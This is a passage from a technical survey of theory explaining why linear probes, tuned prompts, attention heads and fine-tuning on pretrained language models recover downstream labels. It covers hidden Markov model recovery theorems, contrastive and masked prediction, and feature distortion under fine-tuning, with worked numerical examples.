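Topic models partly avoid this trade-off. In these models, each document has its own mixture of k topics, and its words are drawn independently given that mixture. Lee and colleagues construct a latent variable with only k values that makes the word counts of a document's two halves uncorrelated. If Z were the mixture itself, km would be infinite, because there are infinitely many possible mixtures. When the label is a noisy linear function of the expected topic mixture, the number of labels needed again grows only in proportion to k.

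In simulations with Gaussian mixtures, the probe's error rose linearly with k and with ε_CI, as the theory predicts. The simulated data met most of the assumptions by design, so the result doesn't show that the bound is useful for text. A test on school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013 did not enforce conditional independence. A network learned to fill in the face from the area around it, and a linear model on the network's output predicted the year better than models trained directly on the pixels.

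### Topics and redundant halves

The same argument works for contrastive learning, in which a model receives two half-documents and learns to tell whether they come from the same document. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, show that the ideal classifier gives the ratio

g(x, x′) = P(x, x′) / [P(x) P(x′)].

If each document has a single topic, and its halves are independent given that topic, this becomes

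g(x, x′) = Σ_k P(topic k | x) P(x′ | topic k) / P(x′).

For a fixed x′, the ratio is a linear function of the topic posterior given x. The paper therefore represents x by its ratios with a set of reference half-documents, which it calls landmarks. If the landmarks are varied enough, a linear function of these ratios recovers the whole posterior.

Documents that mix topics are harder because there are infinitely many possible mixtures. For these documents, the paper assumes that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in no other topic. With suitable landmarks, a linear probe can then compute the expected value of any polynomial of the topic proportions up to a chosen degree. For K topics and degree d, this takes (K+d)!/(K! d!) landmarks. Ten topics, for example, require 66 landmarks for degree 2 and 1,001 for degree 4.

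A second paper, Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models*, replaces conditional independence with redundancy. Let ε₁ be the increase in mean squared error from predicting the label with only the first half of a document instead of both halves, and let ε₂ be the same quantity for the second half. Consider a predictor that sees only the first half, imagines the second halves that could follow, and averages the best label predictions from those. Its mean squared distance from the best predictor that uses both halves is at most

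(√ε₁ + √ε₂)².

If using either half alone adds 0.01 to the error, the bound is 0.04. A linear function of m landmark ratios approximates this predictor with squared error proportional to 1/m.

This condition allows both halves of a review to name the same film, but each half must be nearly sufficient to predict the label. A review that gives its verdict only in the last sentence does not meet this requirement.

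### Masked prediction in a Gaussian model

Zhang and Hashimoto (2021), in *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, analyse masked prediction in a simplified setting where each token is a number. A latent vector z, which represents something like the topic, affects every token. Each token also has its own noise, which is correlated between some pairs of tokens to represent direct links such as syntax. The masked model is a linear regression that predicts each token from all the others.

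If the noise terms are uncorrelated, each token is independent of the others given z. The best prediction of x_i is then a_i · E[z | the other tokens], where a_i describes how z affects x_i. Masked regression therefore gives the same result as estimating the latent vector z and then predicting the token from that estimate. With correlated noise, the two predictions differ by an amount that scales with the direct covariances between x_i and the other tokens. Each token's independent noise doesn't add to this difference, but it does increase the error bound for principal component analysis, a standard way to find shared factors.

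Zhang and Hashimoto also tested the idea that masked models learn a task by filling in task-related words. They used word lists to separate these masks from generic ones on three classification datasets. Most of the benefit of pretraining came from the generic masks. Ordinary random masking did as well as a version that excluded the task-related masks.

These experiments used fine-tuned models, so they don't directly test linear probes. Still, the result is easier to explain if most tokens carry some information about a shared latent variable than if pretraining helps only through a few words like "good" and "boring".

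### Hidden Markov models

Wei and colleagues prove a recovery theorem for a masked language model whose text comes from a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM generates text from a chain of unobserved states, H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on. These are usually called hidden states, but "latent states" is less easily confused with the vectors f(x) inside a network. Each latent state depends only on the one before it, with transition probabilities given by a matrix A. From position 1 onwards, the state H_i emits the token X_i, with probabilities given by that state's column of a matrix W. Neither matrix changes with position.

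The theorem assumes that the pretrained model is perfect. At each position i, its output G_i(x) is the exact distribution of token i given all the other tokens. For a text x of T tokens, the true label is positive when

μ · P[H₀ | X_1:T = x] ≥ 0

for some fixed weight vector μ. A threshold of zero is no restriction, because μ can absorb any other threshold, just as the weights of a natural task can absorb an offset.

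Two further conditions are needed:

- **Non-degeneracy.** The columns of W are linearly independent, so no latent state's token distribution is a linear combination of the others.
- **Regularity.** The chain is ergodic, meaning that it can reach every state and gradually forgets where it started, and H₀ has a positive probability of being in each state.

Under these conditions, Theorem 3.3 guarantees that some weight vector b gives the true label of every possible text:

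the label is positive exactly when b · G₁(x′) ≥ 0, where x′ = (∅, x₁, …, x_T).

The symbol ∅ is a placeholder token in front of the text. Without it, the model's prediction at position 1 would not use x₁, because x₁ is the token it predicts. The placeholder moves the text one position to the right, so the prediction at position 1 uses the whole text.

### Why the theorem holds

Given H₁, the token at position 1 is independent of all later tokens. The conditional-independence identity therefore gives

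G₁(x′) = P[X₁ | X_2:T+1 = x] = W · P[H₁ | X_2:T+1 = x].

By non-degeneracy, W has a left inverse W†. Multiplying by it recovers the posterior of H₁ given the shifted text:

W† G₁(x′) = P[H₁ | X_2:T+1 = x].

The label, however, depends on the posterior of H₀ given the unshifted text. In both cases the latent state is the one just before the text begins. The transition and emission probabilities are the same at every position, so

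P(X_2:T+1 = x | H₁ = h) = P(X_1:T = x | H₀ = h).

The two posteriors can differ only because H₀ and H₁ may have different prior probabilities. Applying Bayes' rule to each gives

P(H₁ = h | X_2:T+1 = x) = r(x) · [P(H₁ = h) / P(H₀ = h)] · P(H₀ = h | X_1:T = x),

where r(x) = P(X_1:T = x) / P(X_2:T+1 = x). Regularity ensures that all these ratios are positive and finite.

Let D be the diagonal matrix of the ratios P(H₁ = h) / P(H₀ = h). Dividing each entry of the recovered posterior by its ratio and then applying μ gives

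μ · D⁻¹ W† G₁(x′) = r(x) · μ · P[H₀ | X_1:T = x].

The left side is a linear function of the model's output with weights b. The right side is the true score times r(x), which is always positive, so the linear function has the same sign as the true score, which completes the proof.

In general, the head recovers only the sign of the score, because r(x) varies from text to text. If the chain starts in its long-run distribution, however, H₀ and H₁ have the same prior, so r(x) is 1 and the head gives the score itself. For other chains, the entries of D⁻¹W†G₁(x′) add up to r(x), so dividing one linear function of the output by another recovers the score. This ratio is not linear in the output, so the theorem covers classification but not regression.

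The identity also applies to models that predict the next token from the text before it:

P[X_T+1 | X_1:T = x] = W A · P[H_T | X_1:T = x].

If the columns of WA are linearly independent, a linear head recovers the exact posterior of the last latent state. This needs no placeholder or reweighting, but it gives information about the end of the text, not H₀.

The theorem doesn't require the text to determine the HMM. If two different HMMs gave the same predictions and both met the conditions of Theorem 3.3, a linear head could recover the labels defined by either one, and only the head's weights would differ. *Masked prediction tasks* (2022) studies the separate question of when optimal predictions determine an HMM's parameters up to a renaming of its states.

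### An example with two latent states

Suppose a reviewer's attitude is A (favourable) or B (hostile), and the vocabulary is "good", "long" and "boring". State A emits these tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and state B with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Let the chain start in its long-run distribution, so that no reweighting is needed, and let q be the posterior probability of A. The model's output is then

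P("good") = 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.6q,
P("long") = 0.3 − 0.1q,
P("boring") = 0.6 − 0.5q.

If the label is positive when q is at least 0.5, it is positive exactly when the probability of "good" is at least 0.4. Since the three probabilities sum to one, this is the same as requiring

0.6 P("good") − 0.4 P("long") − 0.4 P("boring") ≥ 0.

The head's weights are therefore (0.6, −0.4, −0.4), and its score equals 0.6(q − 0.5).

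For example, suppose the state stays the same at each step with probability 0.8, and the text is the single token "good". If the state before the token is A, "good" follows with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it is B, the probability is 0.22. A and B are equally likely beforehand, so q = 0.58/0.80 = 0.725. The model gives "good" a probability of 0.535 in the placeholder's position, the score is 0.135, and the label is positive.

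The weights (0.35, 0.35, −0.65) also work, because the condition q ≥ 0.5 also means that the probability of "boring" is at most 0.35. With three tokens and two states, W has more than one left inverse. They all give the same result when the predictions are exact, but their results can differ when the predictions contain errors.

Reweighting matters when the chain doesn't start in its long-run distribution. Suppose H₀ is equally likely to be A or B, A stays A with probability 0.9, and B changes to A with probability 0.7. Then H₁ is A with probability 0.8, and the ratios in D are 1.6 and 0.4. If the posterior probability that H₀ is A is 0.4 given a text, the posterior probability that H₁ is A is about 0.73 given the shifted text. A head with the old threshold would wrongly label this text positive. The correct head labels a text positive only if the posterior for H₁ is at least 0.8, which means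 "good" must have a probability of at least 0.58. Here "good" has a probability of 0.54, so the correct head labels the text negative.

With only two latent states, a linear probe on the network's final hidden state f(x) can apply the same rule by comparing the logits of two words. The logit of "good" minus the logit of "boring" increases with q and equals log(0.4/0.35), about 0.13, when q is 0.5, so the probe should use that value as its threshold. With three or more latent states, the boundary is generally curved in f(x), as it was for sums of word probabilities, and the theorem doesn't extend to this case.

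### When two posteriors look the same

Non-degeneracy fails whenever there are more latent states than tokens. Suppose there are three states and two tokens, and the columns of W are (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9). One text may show that the state is certainly the second, and another that it is the first or the third with probability 0.5 each. The token distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

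Suppose the label is positive when the second state has a probability of at least one half. These texts then have different labels, so no classifier on the model's output, linear or not, can label both correctly.

A linear head can still recover some labels, such as which of the first and third states is more probable, because the probability of the first token minus 0.5 equals 0.4 times the difference between those states' posteriors. Non-degeneracy guarantees recovery for every possible μ, but a weaker condition may be enough for a particular μ. If the chain starts in its long-run distribution, it is enough for μ to be a linear combination of the rows of W.

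Having at least as many tokens as states doesn't guarantee that the columns are linearly independent. If one state's token distribution is an average of two others, the columns are linearly dependent no matter how large the vocabulary is.

Nearly identical columns cause a less obvious problem. Suppose two states emit the first of two tokens with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. These columns are linearly independent, so the theorem applies. The first token's probability is 0.49 + 0.02q, so an error of 0.01 in it changes the estimate of q by 0.5, enough to move it from complete uncertainty to certainty. In the film-review example, an error of 0.01 in the probability of "good" changes the estimate by only 0.017.

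In general, let s be the smallest singular value of W, the shortest length that W can give to a vector of length 1. With the best choice of left inverse, an error of length e in the token distribution causes an error of at most e/s in the posterior. The value of s also affects the size of the head's weights. A head whose score is exactly q − 0.5 needs weights of 1, −0.67 and −0.67 for the film reviews, but 25 and −25 for the nearly equal states. With weights that large, Saunshi and colleagues' bound again requires a far smaller pretraining gap.

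Theorem 3.3 has no such bound, because it assumes that the pretraining gap is zero. It also puts no limit on the size of the weights, so using it to show that the task is natural requires letting B be as large as necessary.

### Are the token probabilities exact enough?

No real model predicts tokens perfectly, but models can come close on text from an HMM. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave sequences from 75 HMMs to 12 open-weight language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each HMM had four latent states and a vocabulary of two, four or eight tokens. Without further training, the models had to infer the pattern from the sequence itself. As the sequence grew towards 4,096 tokens, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew the HMM's parameters, although the researchers report some failures.

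That makes it reasonable to assume exact predictions for long sequences from a simple HMM. The assumption is less convincing for short texts, where these models still had to learn the pattern, and for natural language, which doesn't come from a four-state HMM.

Some of these HMMs had four latent states and only two tokens. Because of this degeneracy, no linear head on a model's next-token predictions could recover every posterior, even if those predictions were perfect.

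Dai and colleagues also trained a small transformer on sequences from a single HMM with three latent states and three tokens. One layer with one attention head was enough for good predictions. The model attended mostly to recent tokens, and its output layer closely matched the best linear predictor based on the last eight. A network can therefore predict well without computing the exact posterior from the whole text. Theorem 3.3 would still apply if the network's probabilities were exact, however it computed them. But a predictor that ignores older tokens will make errors on texts where those tokens matter, and the linear head magnifies these errors if the columns of W are nearly equal.

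### Are there few enough latent states?

The limit on the number of latent states is harder to defend, and Wei and colleagues expect it to fail for real text. HMMs with more latent states make better language models, so a realistic one would probably have more states than the vocabulary has tokens. A latent state has to record everything that affects what comes next. Fifty grammatical roles, 1,000 topics and three attitudes already give 150,000 combinations, about three times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary. Wei and colleagues weaken the condition by tuning a prompt or adding a persistent memory to the HMM.

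Probes on a network's internal states may also avoid the limit, because those states can contain information that the next-token distribution doesn't. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from small HMMs. They then used linear regression to predict the posterior over latent states from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

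One HMM, Mess3, had three latent states and three tokens. Its possible posteriors form a fractal pattern in a triangle, and a linear map from the final 64-dimensional residual stream reproduced that pattern. The fit improved during training and held up when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the posteriors between contexts, so the regression was not producing it from arbitrary data.

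A second process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit still matters because it helps determine the third. Many of this process's 36 possible posteriors therefore give identical next-token distributions, as in the example with three states and two tokens.

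In the transformer trained on this process, a linear map from the final residual stream didn't recover the posterior, but a linear map from all the layers combined did. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token distributions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information needed for later predictions, but not in its last layer.

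This result supports the theory's account of what a head on the output can recover, but also shows that a probe with access to earlier layers can recover more. That may be one reason probes on middle layers often do better than probes on the last layer. The evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial processes, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in large language models.

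### Is the label linear in the posterior?

Theorem 3.3 also assumes that the true label comes from thresholding a linear function of the posterior. This is reasonable for a question like "is the reviewer more likely to be favourable than hostile?", but it fails for "is the reviewer's attitude unclear?" With two attitudes, the answer might be yes when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. A linear function of q crosses its threshold only once, so it can't pick out an interval in the middle, though a nonlinear classifier on the same output could.

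When a label involves several latent states, even a nonlinear classifier on G₁(x′) may fail. For example, predicting whether a reviewer's attitude changed between the beginning and the end of a review requires the joint posterior of two states, which the posterior of H₀ alone doesn't determine.

The choice of H₀ is also awkward for properties of a whole document. In an ergodic chain, a state's influence on later states fades with distance. If a two-state chain stays in the same state with probability 0.8, the effect of the starting state is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. After ten steps, starting in A rather than B raises the probability of being in A by only 0.006. Tokens late in a long review would therefore carry almost no information about H₀, even though a reader would often learn the most about the reviewer's opinion from the final paragraph.

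## 2021 onwards: attention heads, tuned prompts and fine-tuning

A linear head alone can fail when there are more latent states than tokens, or when the label depends on a property that holds throughout the text. Wei and colleagues keep the pretrained weights frozen in both cases. They add a trainable prompt to handle the excess states. For properties of the whole text, they model the property as a latent variable that never changes and add an attention head that selects which positions to use. Later theoretical work is mostly about what happens when training updates the rest of the network along with the head.

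### A tuned prompt as a made-up token

A network first turns each token of a written prompt, such as "This movie is", into a vector called its embedding. A researcher can therefore prepend vectors that match no token and adjust them by gradient descent on labelled examples, a method called soft prompt tuning. Each task gets its own prompt and its own head, and the network's weights stay the same.

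Proving anything about such a prompt requires specifying what the model does with a vector that matches no token. Wei and colleagues represent each token z by its row of the emission matrix W, whose entries are the probabilities that each latent state emits z. An ideal predictor for an HMM needs no other information about a token. The standard message-passing algorithm combines these rows with the transition probabilities to compute the posterior, and it runs equally well on any other vector with entries between 0 and 1. Wei and colleagues assume that the pretrained network carries out this algorithm, even on vectors that did not appear in training.

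A prompt vector u then has the same effect as a made-up token that latent state h emits with probability u_h. If u is 1 for some states and 0 for the rest, the token shows that the chain is in one of the states marked 1.

This is a generous idealisation, because a real transformer's embeddings are not emission probabilities and pretraining tests the network only on the embeddings of real tokens. The result is best read as describing what a prompt could do for an ideal predictor.

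### Fewer states need distinct emissions

Theorem 3.3 needed the columns of W to be linearly independent for every latent state. Assumption 3.5 replaces this with a requirement on a smaller set H\* of essential states:

- The columns of W for the states in H\* are linearly independent.
- The label's weight vector μ is zero outside H\*.
- There is a set of states B such that H\* contains exactly the states that the chain can reach in one step from B.

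Theorem 3.6 adds the regularity condition from before and guarantees that some prompt u and head weights b give the true label of every possible text:

the label is positive exactly when b · Ḡ₂(u, ∅, x) ≥ 0.

The input consists of the prompt vector, the placeholder and the text. The head takes the model's prediction at the placeholder, which is in position 2.

In the proof, u is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. The prompt places H₁ in B, so H₂ must be in H\*. By Bayes' rule,

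P(H₂ = h | prompt, x) ∝ c(h) · P(H₀ = h | x), where c(h) = P(prompt, H₂ = h) / P(H₀ = h).

The factor c(h) is positive on H\* and zero elsewhere, so only the columns of W for essential states contribute to the model's prediction. Because these columns are linearly independent, a linear function can recover their coefficients from the prediction. Dividing by c(h) and applying μ gives the true score times a positive number that varies with the text. As in Theorem 3.3, the head recovers the sign of the score but not its size.

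In a small example where the prompt makes the difference, states 1, 2 and 3 emit the token "a" with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and otherwise emit "b". The state stays the same at each step with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to the next, with 3 returning to 1. All three states are equally likely at the start. The label is positive when state 1 is at least as probable as state 2 just before the text, so μ is (1, −1, 0).

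| Text | Posterior of states 1, 2, 3 | True label | P("a") without prompt | P("a") with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 | positive | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| a b | 0.29, 0.53, 0.18 | negative | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| b a a a a | 0.37, 0.20, 0.43 | positive | 0.48 | 0.88 |

With two tokens, a linear head is a threshold on the probability of "a". Without the prompt, no threshold works, because that probability for the negative text falls between those for the two positive texts. The prompt (1, 0, 0) conditions the model on the chain having been in state 1 one step earlier, which leaves only states 1 and 2 possible. A threshold of 0.86 then labels every text correctly, including those not in the table.

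The assumption covers fewer cases than it appears to. In Theorem 3.3, adding a constant to all of μ's weights could account for a threshold other than zero. Here that would usually make every weight non-zero and every state essential. In the example, the assumption covers the question of whether state 1 is more probable than state 2, but not whether state 1 has a probability of at least 0.5.

Because of the reachability requirement, the theorem helps only if many transitions are impossible. That is plausible for grammar, where some parts of speech never follow others, but less so for shifts of topic or mood. If every state can follow every other, any choice of B leads to all the states, and the assumption becomes full non-degeneracy again.

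### A memory that lasts for the whole text

A tuned prompt does not stop the influence of H₀ from fading, so Wei and colleagues add a memory to the HMM. The memory has several cells, and the process draws their contents once per text and never changes them. The latent state at each position now consists of a syntax state, such as a part of speech, and an index that selects a cell. The token depends on both and on the contents of the selected cell.

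Their example is the sentence "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily." One cell stores the subject (cow), another the location (pasture) and a third the sentiment (happily). "Cow" and "rolled" depend on the subject cell, while "pasture" and "grass" depend on the location cell. The label is a linear classifier on the posterior of a single cell, so sentiment analysis would use the sentiment cell. Because the memory stays fixed, a verdict in the last line of a long review is as informative about that cell as one in the first line.

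Formally this is still an HMM, whose state combines the whole memory with the current index and syntax. But two states that differ only in a cell the current token doesn't use have identical token distributions. Non-degeneracy therefore always fails when there is more than one cell, and Theorem 3.3 doesn't apply.

### How an attention head finds the informative words

A single attention head replaces the linear head. It reads the model's prediction G_i at every position i and gives each position a score that is linear in G_i. It then averages a further quantity, the value, over the positions with the highest score. Ordinary attention weights all positions with a softmax, which approaches this rule as the norm of the head's query vector goes to infinity.

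Assumption 4.2 requires some latent states that draw on the relevant cell to be "recoverable". The token distributions for these states, across all possible contents of the cell, must be linearly independent, and no non-zero linear combination of them may equal a linear combination of the other states' token distributions. Those other distributions may depend on one another in any way. This allows for articles such as "a" and "the", which carry almost no information about the location in the example, whereas a noun drawn from the location cell carries a lot.

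Theorem 4.3 covers any text with at least one informative position, meaning a position where the other tokens make it certain that the latent state is recoverable. One fixed attention head gives the true label for every such text.

The proof constructs the attention head. Under Assumption 4.2, a linear function of G_i gives the joint probability of each recoverable state and each possible content m of the relevant cell, given all tokens except x_i. Summing these probabilities gives the probability that position i is in a recoverable state, which the head uses as its score. The score is 1 at the informative positions and less than 1 everywhere else, so the head selects the informative positions.

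The prediction G_i ignores the token x_i itself, so the value has to bring it back in. The head multiplies each joint probability by the probability that the state and content would emit x_i, which it takes from a trainable token embedding. Applying μ then gives

value_i = P(x_i | all other tokens) · μ · P[relevant cell | x].

The first factor is positive, so every selected position has the right sign, and so does their average.

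Suppose the memory holds one attitude, A or B, with equal probability. Articles are always "the" and nouns are always "film". Adjectives are "good" with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, and otherwise "boring". Each article is followed by an adjective, each adjective by a noun, and each noun by either an article or an adjective. In "the good film the good film", positions 2 and 5 must be adjectives, so the head selects them.

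At position 2, the only evidence from the other tokens is the second "good", which makes the probability of A 0.8, so the model predicts "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. From this prediction the head recovers the probabilities of A and B, 0.8 and 0.2. It multiplies them by the probabilities of the observed "good" under A and B, also 0.8 and 0.2, and gets 0.64 for A and 0.04 for B. If μ is (1, −1), the value is 0.60 and the label is positive. At a placeholder in front of the text, the model predicts "film" under either attitude, because only a noun can come before an article, so a linear head there would get no information about the attitude.

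Separate cells also reduce the number of token distributions. In the earlier count, 50 grammatical roles, 1,000 topics and three attitudes gave 150,000 combined states. If topic and attitude occupy different cells and each token depends on only one of them, there are only 50 × 1,003 token distributions, about as many as GPT-2 has tokens. Most of these needn't be independent, but they can't span the whole space of token distributions, because then nothing would distinguish the recoverable states from the rest.

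The theorem's weak point is that it requires certainty, meaning a probability of exactly 1. Wei and colleagues rightly argue that the syntax of a word is usually clear from the full sentence, but the theorem doesn't cover positions that are only probably informative.

Theorem 4.6 adds a tuned prompt to the attention head. In the main case, with a single memory cell, the prompt restricts the cell's possible contents to those with non-zero weight in μ. If the cell holds one of 1,000 topics and the task is to say whether sport or business is more probable, only the token distributions for those two topics now have to be independent. The theorem doesn't require reachability, because whatever the prompt reveals about the memory stays true at every position. In the plain HMM, the chain moves on after the prompt, so the proof has to track where it can go. To simplify the proof, Theorem 4.6 assumes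 that the chain starts in its long-run distribution. It covers the same texts as Theorem 4.3.

### Simulations with ten tokens

Wei and colleagues tested these predictions on a six-layer version of BERT that they pretrained on text from random HMMs. Each HMM had a vocabulary of 10 tokens and 4, 8, 10, 15, 25 or 30 latent states. For the downstream task, they gave the model inputs of length 129 with the first token masked. They computed the exact posterior of the latent state at the masked position and labelled the text with a sparse linear function of that posterior, with six non-zero weights. They trained the head on 5,000 labelled examples.

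One version trained only a linear head on the model's probabilities for the masked token, and the other also trained a prompt of 20 vectors. Averaged over 20 trials, the prompt improved accuracy for every number of latent states, and it helped most when there were more states than tokens. Theorem 3.6 predicts this pattern.

However, Theorem 3.3 alone doesn't explain why the prompt also helped with 4 or 8 states, where a linear head should suffice if W is non-degenerate. The reason could be that the pretrained model's predictions weren't exact, or that random emission matrices can have nearly dependent columns. A prompt of 20 vectors also has many more trainable parameters than the single vector in the theorem. The random HMMs suited the theory because the procedure that generated them concentrated each state's transitions on a few others.

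The memory experiment used one cell with 2, 3, 5 or 7 possible contents and four other latent states. An attention head on all the model's predictions reached nearly 100% accuracy at every size over five trials, even when there were 28 combinations of content and state but only 10 tokens. A linear head on text from ordinary HMMs did worse, but that comparison changes the data, the label and the head at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attention. A fixed attitude that influences many of 129 tokens is also easier to infer than the latent state at one position.

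### Maximum likelihood and a general class of predictors

Wei and colleagues assume perfect pretraining and prove only that a good prompt and head exist. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, bound how much data is needed for both pretraining and the downstream task. They also allow any class of downstream predictors, including linear heads.

In the setting Ge and colleagues study, a latent variable z connects the input x to the label y, and x and y are independent given z. A learner first fits a model φ of x and z to m unlabelled inputs by maximum likelihood. It then freezes φ and uses n labelled examples to choose the best predictor ψ from a class Ψ. If y is β · z plus noise, the best predictor under squared loss is β · E[z | x]. They point out that this matches the usual practice of training a linear head β on a representation E[z |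 x] that a deep network has learned.

Pretraining doesn't always help in this setting. Suppose x is standard Gaussian noise and z = Ax for an unknown matrix A. The distribution of x is the same for every A, so no amount of unlabelled data reveals anything about z. To exclude such cases, the paper requires that for every model φ

TV(p_Tφ(x, z), p_φ\*(x, z)) ≤ κ · TV(p_φ(x), p_φ\*(x)),

where φ\* is the true model and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In words, a model that is nearly right about x must be nearly right about how x relates to z. The transformation T allows for harmless differences. If two models number the same clusters differently, for example, the downstream predictor can renumber them, so the condition ignores the difference.

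Under this informativeness condition, the excess risk for a bounded loss is at most of order

κ√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. C_Φ and C_Ψ measure the complexity of the two classes. Learning everything from labels gives a bound of order √(C/n), where C is the complexity of the two classes combined. With a deep network and a linear head, C is far larger than C_Ψ, so pretraining moves most of the cost to the unlabelled data.

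A factor model gives a sharper result. Let x have d coordinates that depend linearly on r hidden factors plus noise, and let y be another noisy linear function of the same factors. With the other constants fixed, the excess risk is of order d/m + r/n, compared with d/n for ordinary linear regression on the labelled data. If d is 10,000, r is 10, m is ten million and n is 1,000, the first expression is 0.011 and the second is 10. The factor κ again increases near degeneracy, growing as the inverse cube of the smallest singular value of the matrix that links the hidden factors to the inputs, much as nearly equal columns of W enlarged the errors of a linear head.

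The general comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that learning from labels alone must do worse. Ge and colleagues don't verify their condition for a language model; their examples are factor models, Gaussian mixtures and contrastive learning. Language models also maximise likelihood, but they give token probabilities rather than a fitted distribution over z, so someone would still have to prove that the condition holds for them.

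### Fine-tuning can distort good features

Wei and colleagues left fine-tuning as an open problem because it depends on the model's internal weights as well as its predictions. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses it in a much simpler network, with two linear layers and no activation function. The network predicts v · Bx, where the matrix B turns an input x into k features and v is the head. The true rule is v\* · B\*x, and pretraining has produced a matrix B₀ close to B\*. Linear probing trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both v and B.

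For one training example, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is 2(v · Bx − y) v xᵀ. The rows of every update to B are therefore combinations of training inputs, so the features don't change for inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs. But the head v adapts to the changed features, and the model then uses the same head on the unchanged ones.

An example with two input dimensions and one feature shows the effect. Suppose the true rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂. This feature is perfect because multiplying it by 2 gives the true rule. If every training input lies along the first axis, a linear probe finds the head v = 2 and predicts correctly for every input, including those off that axis.

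When fine-tuning starts from a head v of zero, the feature becomes b₁x₁ + x₂, where b₁ starts at 1 and only b₁ and v can change. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps b₁² − v² at its starting value of 1. It stops when the rule fits the training data exactly, at v · b₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The final rule is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

If the head starts at 2 instead, the error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. This is the reason to train the head before fine-tuning.

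The general theorem gives a lower bound on fine-tuning's error on shifted data, which include directions absent from the training set. At every moment of training,

√(error) ≥ √σ_min · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here w\* is the true rule as a single weight vector, φ measures how far the initial head is from the true one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The cosine of θ, the largest principal angle, measures how far those features extend outside the span of the training data, and σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the shifted data's second-moment matrix. Because the bound holds throughout training, stopping early can't avoid the problem. As ε approaches zero, the linear probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. When ε is large, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

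On data like the training set, by contrast, fine-tuning has lower error than a probe if the pretrained features can't express the true rule exactly and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum. This is because fine-tuning can correct the features, which a probe leaves fixed.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten distribution shifts between image datasets, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs. Average accuracies were:

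| Method | Data like the training set | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning beat the probe only on the two shifts where the new images closely imitated the old ones. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted data, which a practitioner couldn't do, raised fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3%. The probe reached 67.1% under the same rule.

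The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model, features outside the training span don't move at all. Training the head first cut both distances to about 0.001, which is better support for the theory.

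None of these experiments used text. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments with a small GPT-2, fine-tuning beat a linear probe on the same kind of reviews, which fits half of the pattern, but they didn't compare the two on shifted data.

The theorem about training the head first is also limited. It proves that fine-tuning then keeps zero error on shifted data, but only when the pretrained features are perfect, in which case the probe alone is enough. With imperfect features, the probe leaves some error, which changes the features further during fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) therefore treats the accuracy of the first-stage head as a way to control how far the features move. In two of its experiments, a linear head levelled off at 92% and 78% training accuracy, while a two-layer non-linear head reached 99% and 95% and so left less error to change the features.

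### Fine-tuning as a much larger linear probe

Another line of theory keeps the full network but assumes that its weights barely move. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights. For a small change to θ, the network's output is approximately

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f_θ₀(x).

This is linear in the change of weights, so fine-tuning amounts to fitting a linear probe on the gradient ∇f_θ₀(x), which has one coordinate for every weight in the network. The gradient with respect to the weights of a linear output head is the hidden state, so an ordinary probe is the special case that uses only those coordinates. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

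*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) applies this approach to language models whose head is trained first. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) uses it to explain why two to five passes over the labelled data are usually enough. Sun and Raskutti prove that the linear approximation holds for networks with multi-head attention that start from pretrained weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√width. If training stops at the right time, the mean squared error after N labelled examples is at most of order 1/√N, so halving this bound takes four times as many labels.

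The right stopping time depends on the noise in the labels and on the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Gradient descent fits the directions with large eigenvalues within a few steps. The remaining directions take much longer, and by then the network is largely fitting noise. Training can therefore stop early when a task depends only on the leading directions. Sun and Raskutti also report supporting experiments with the language model GPT-Neo.

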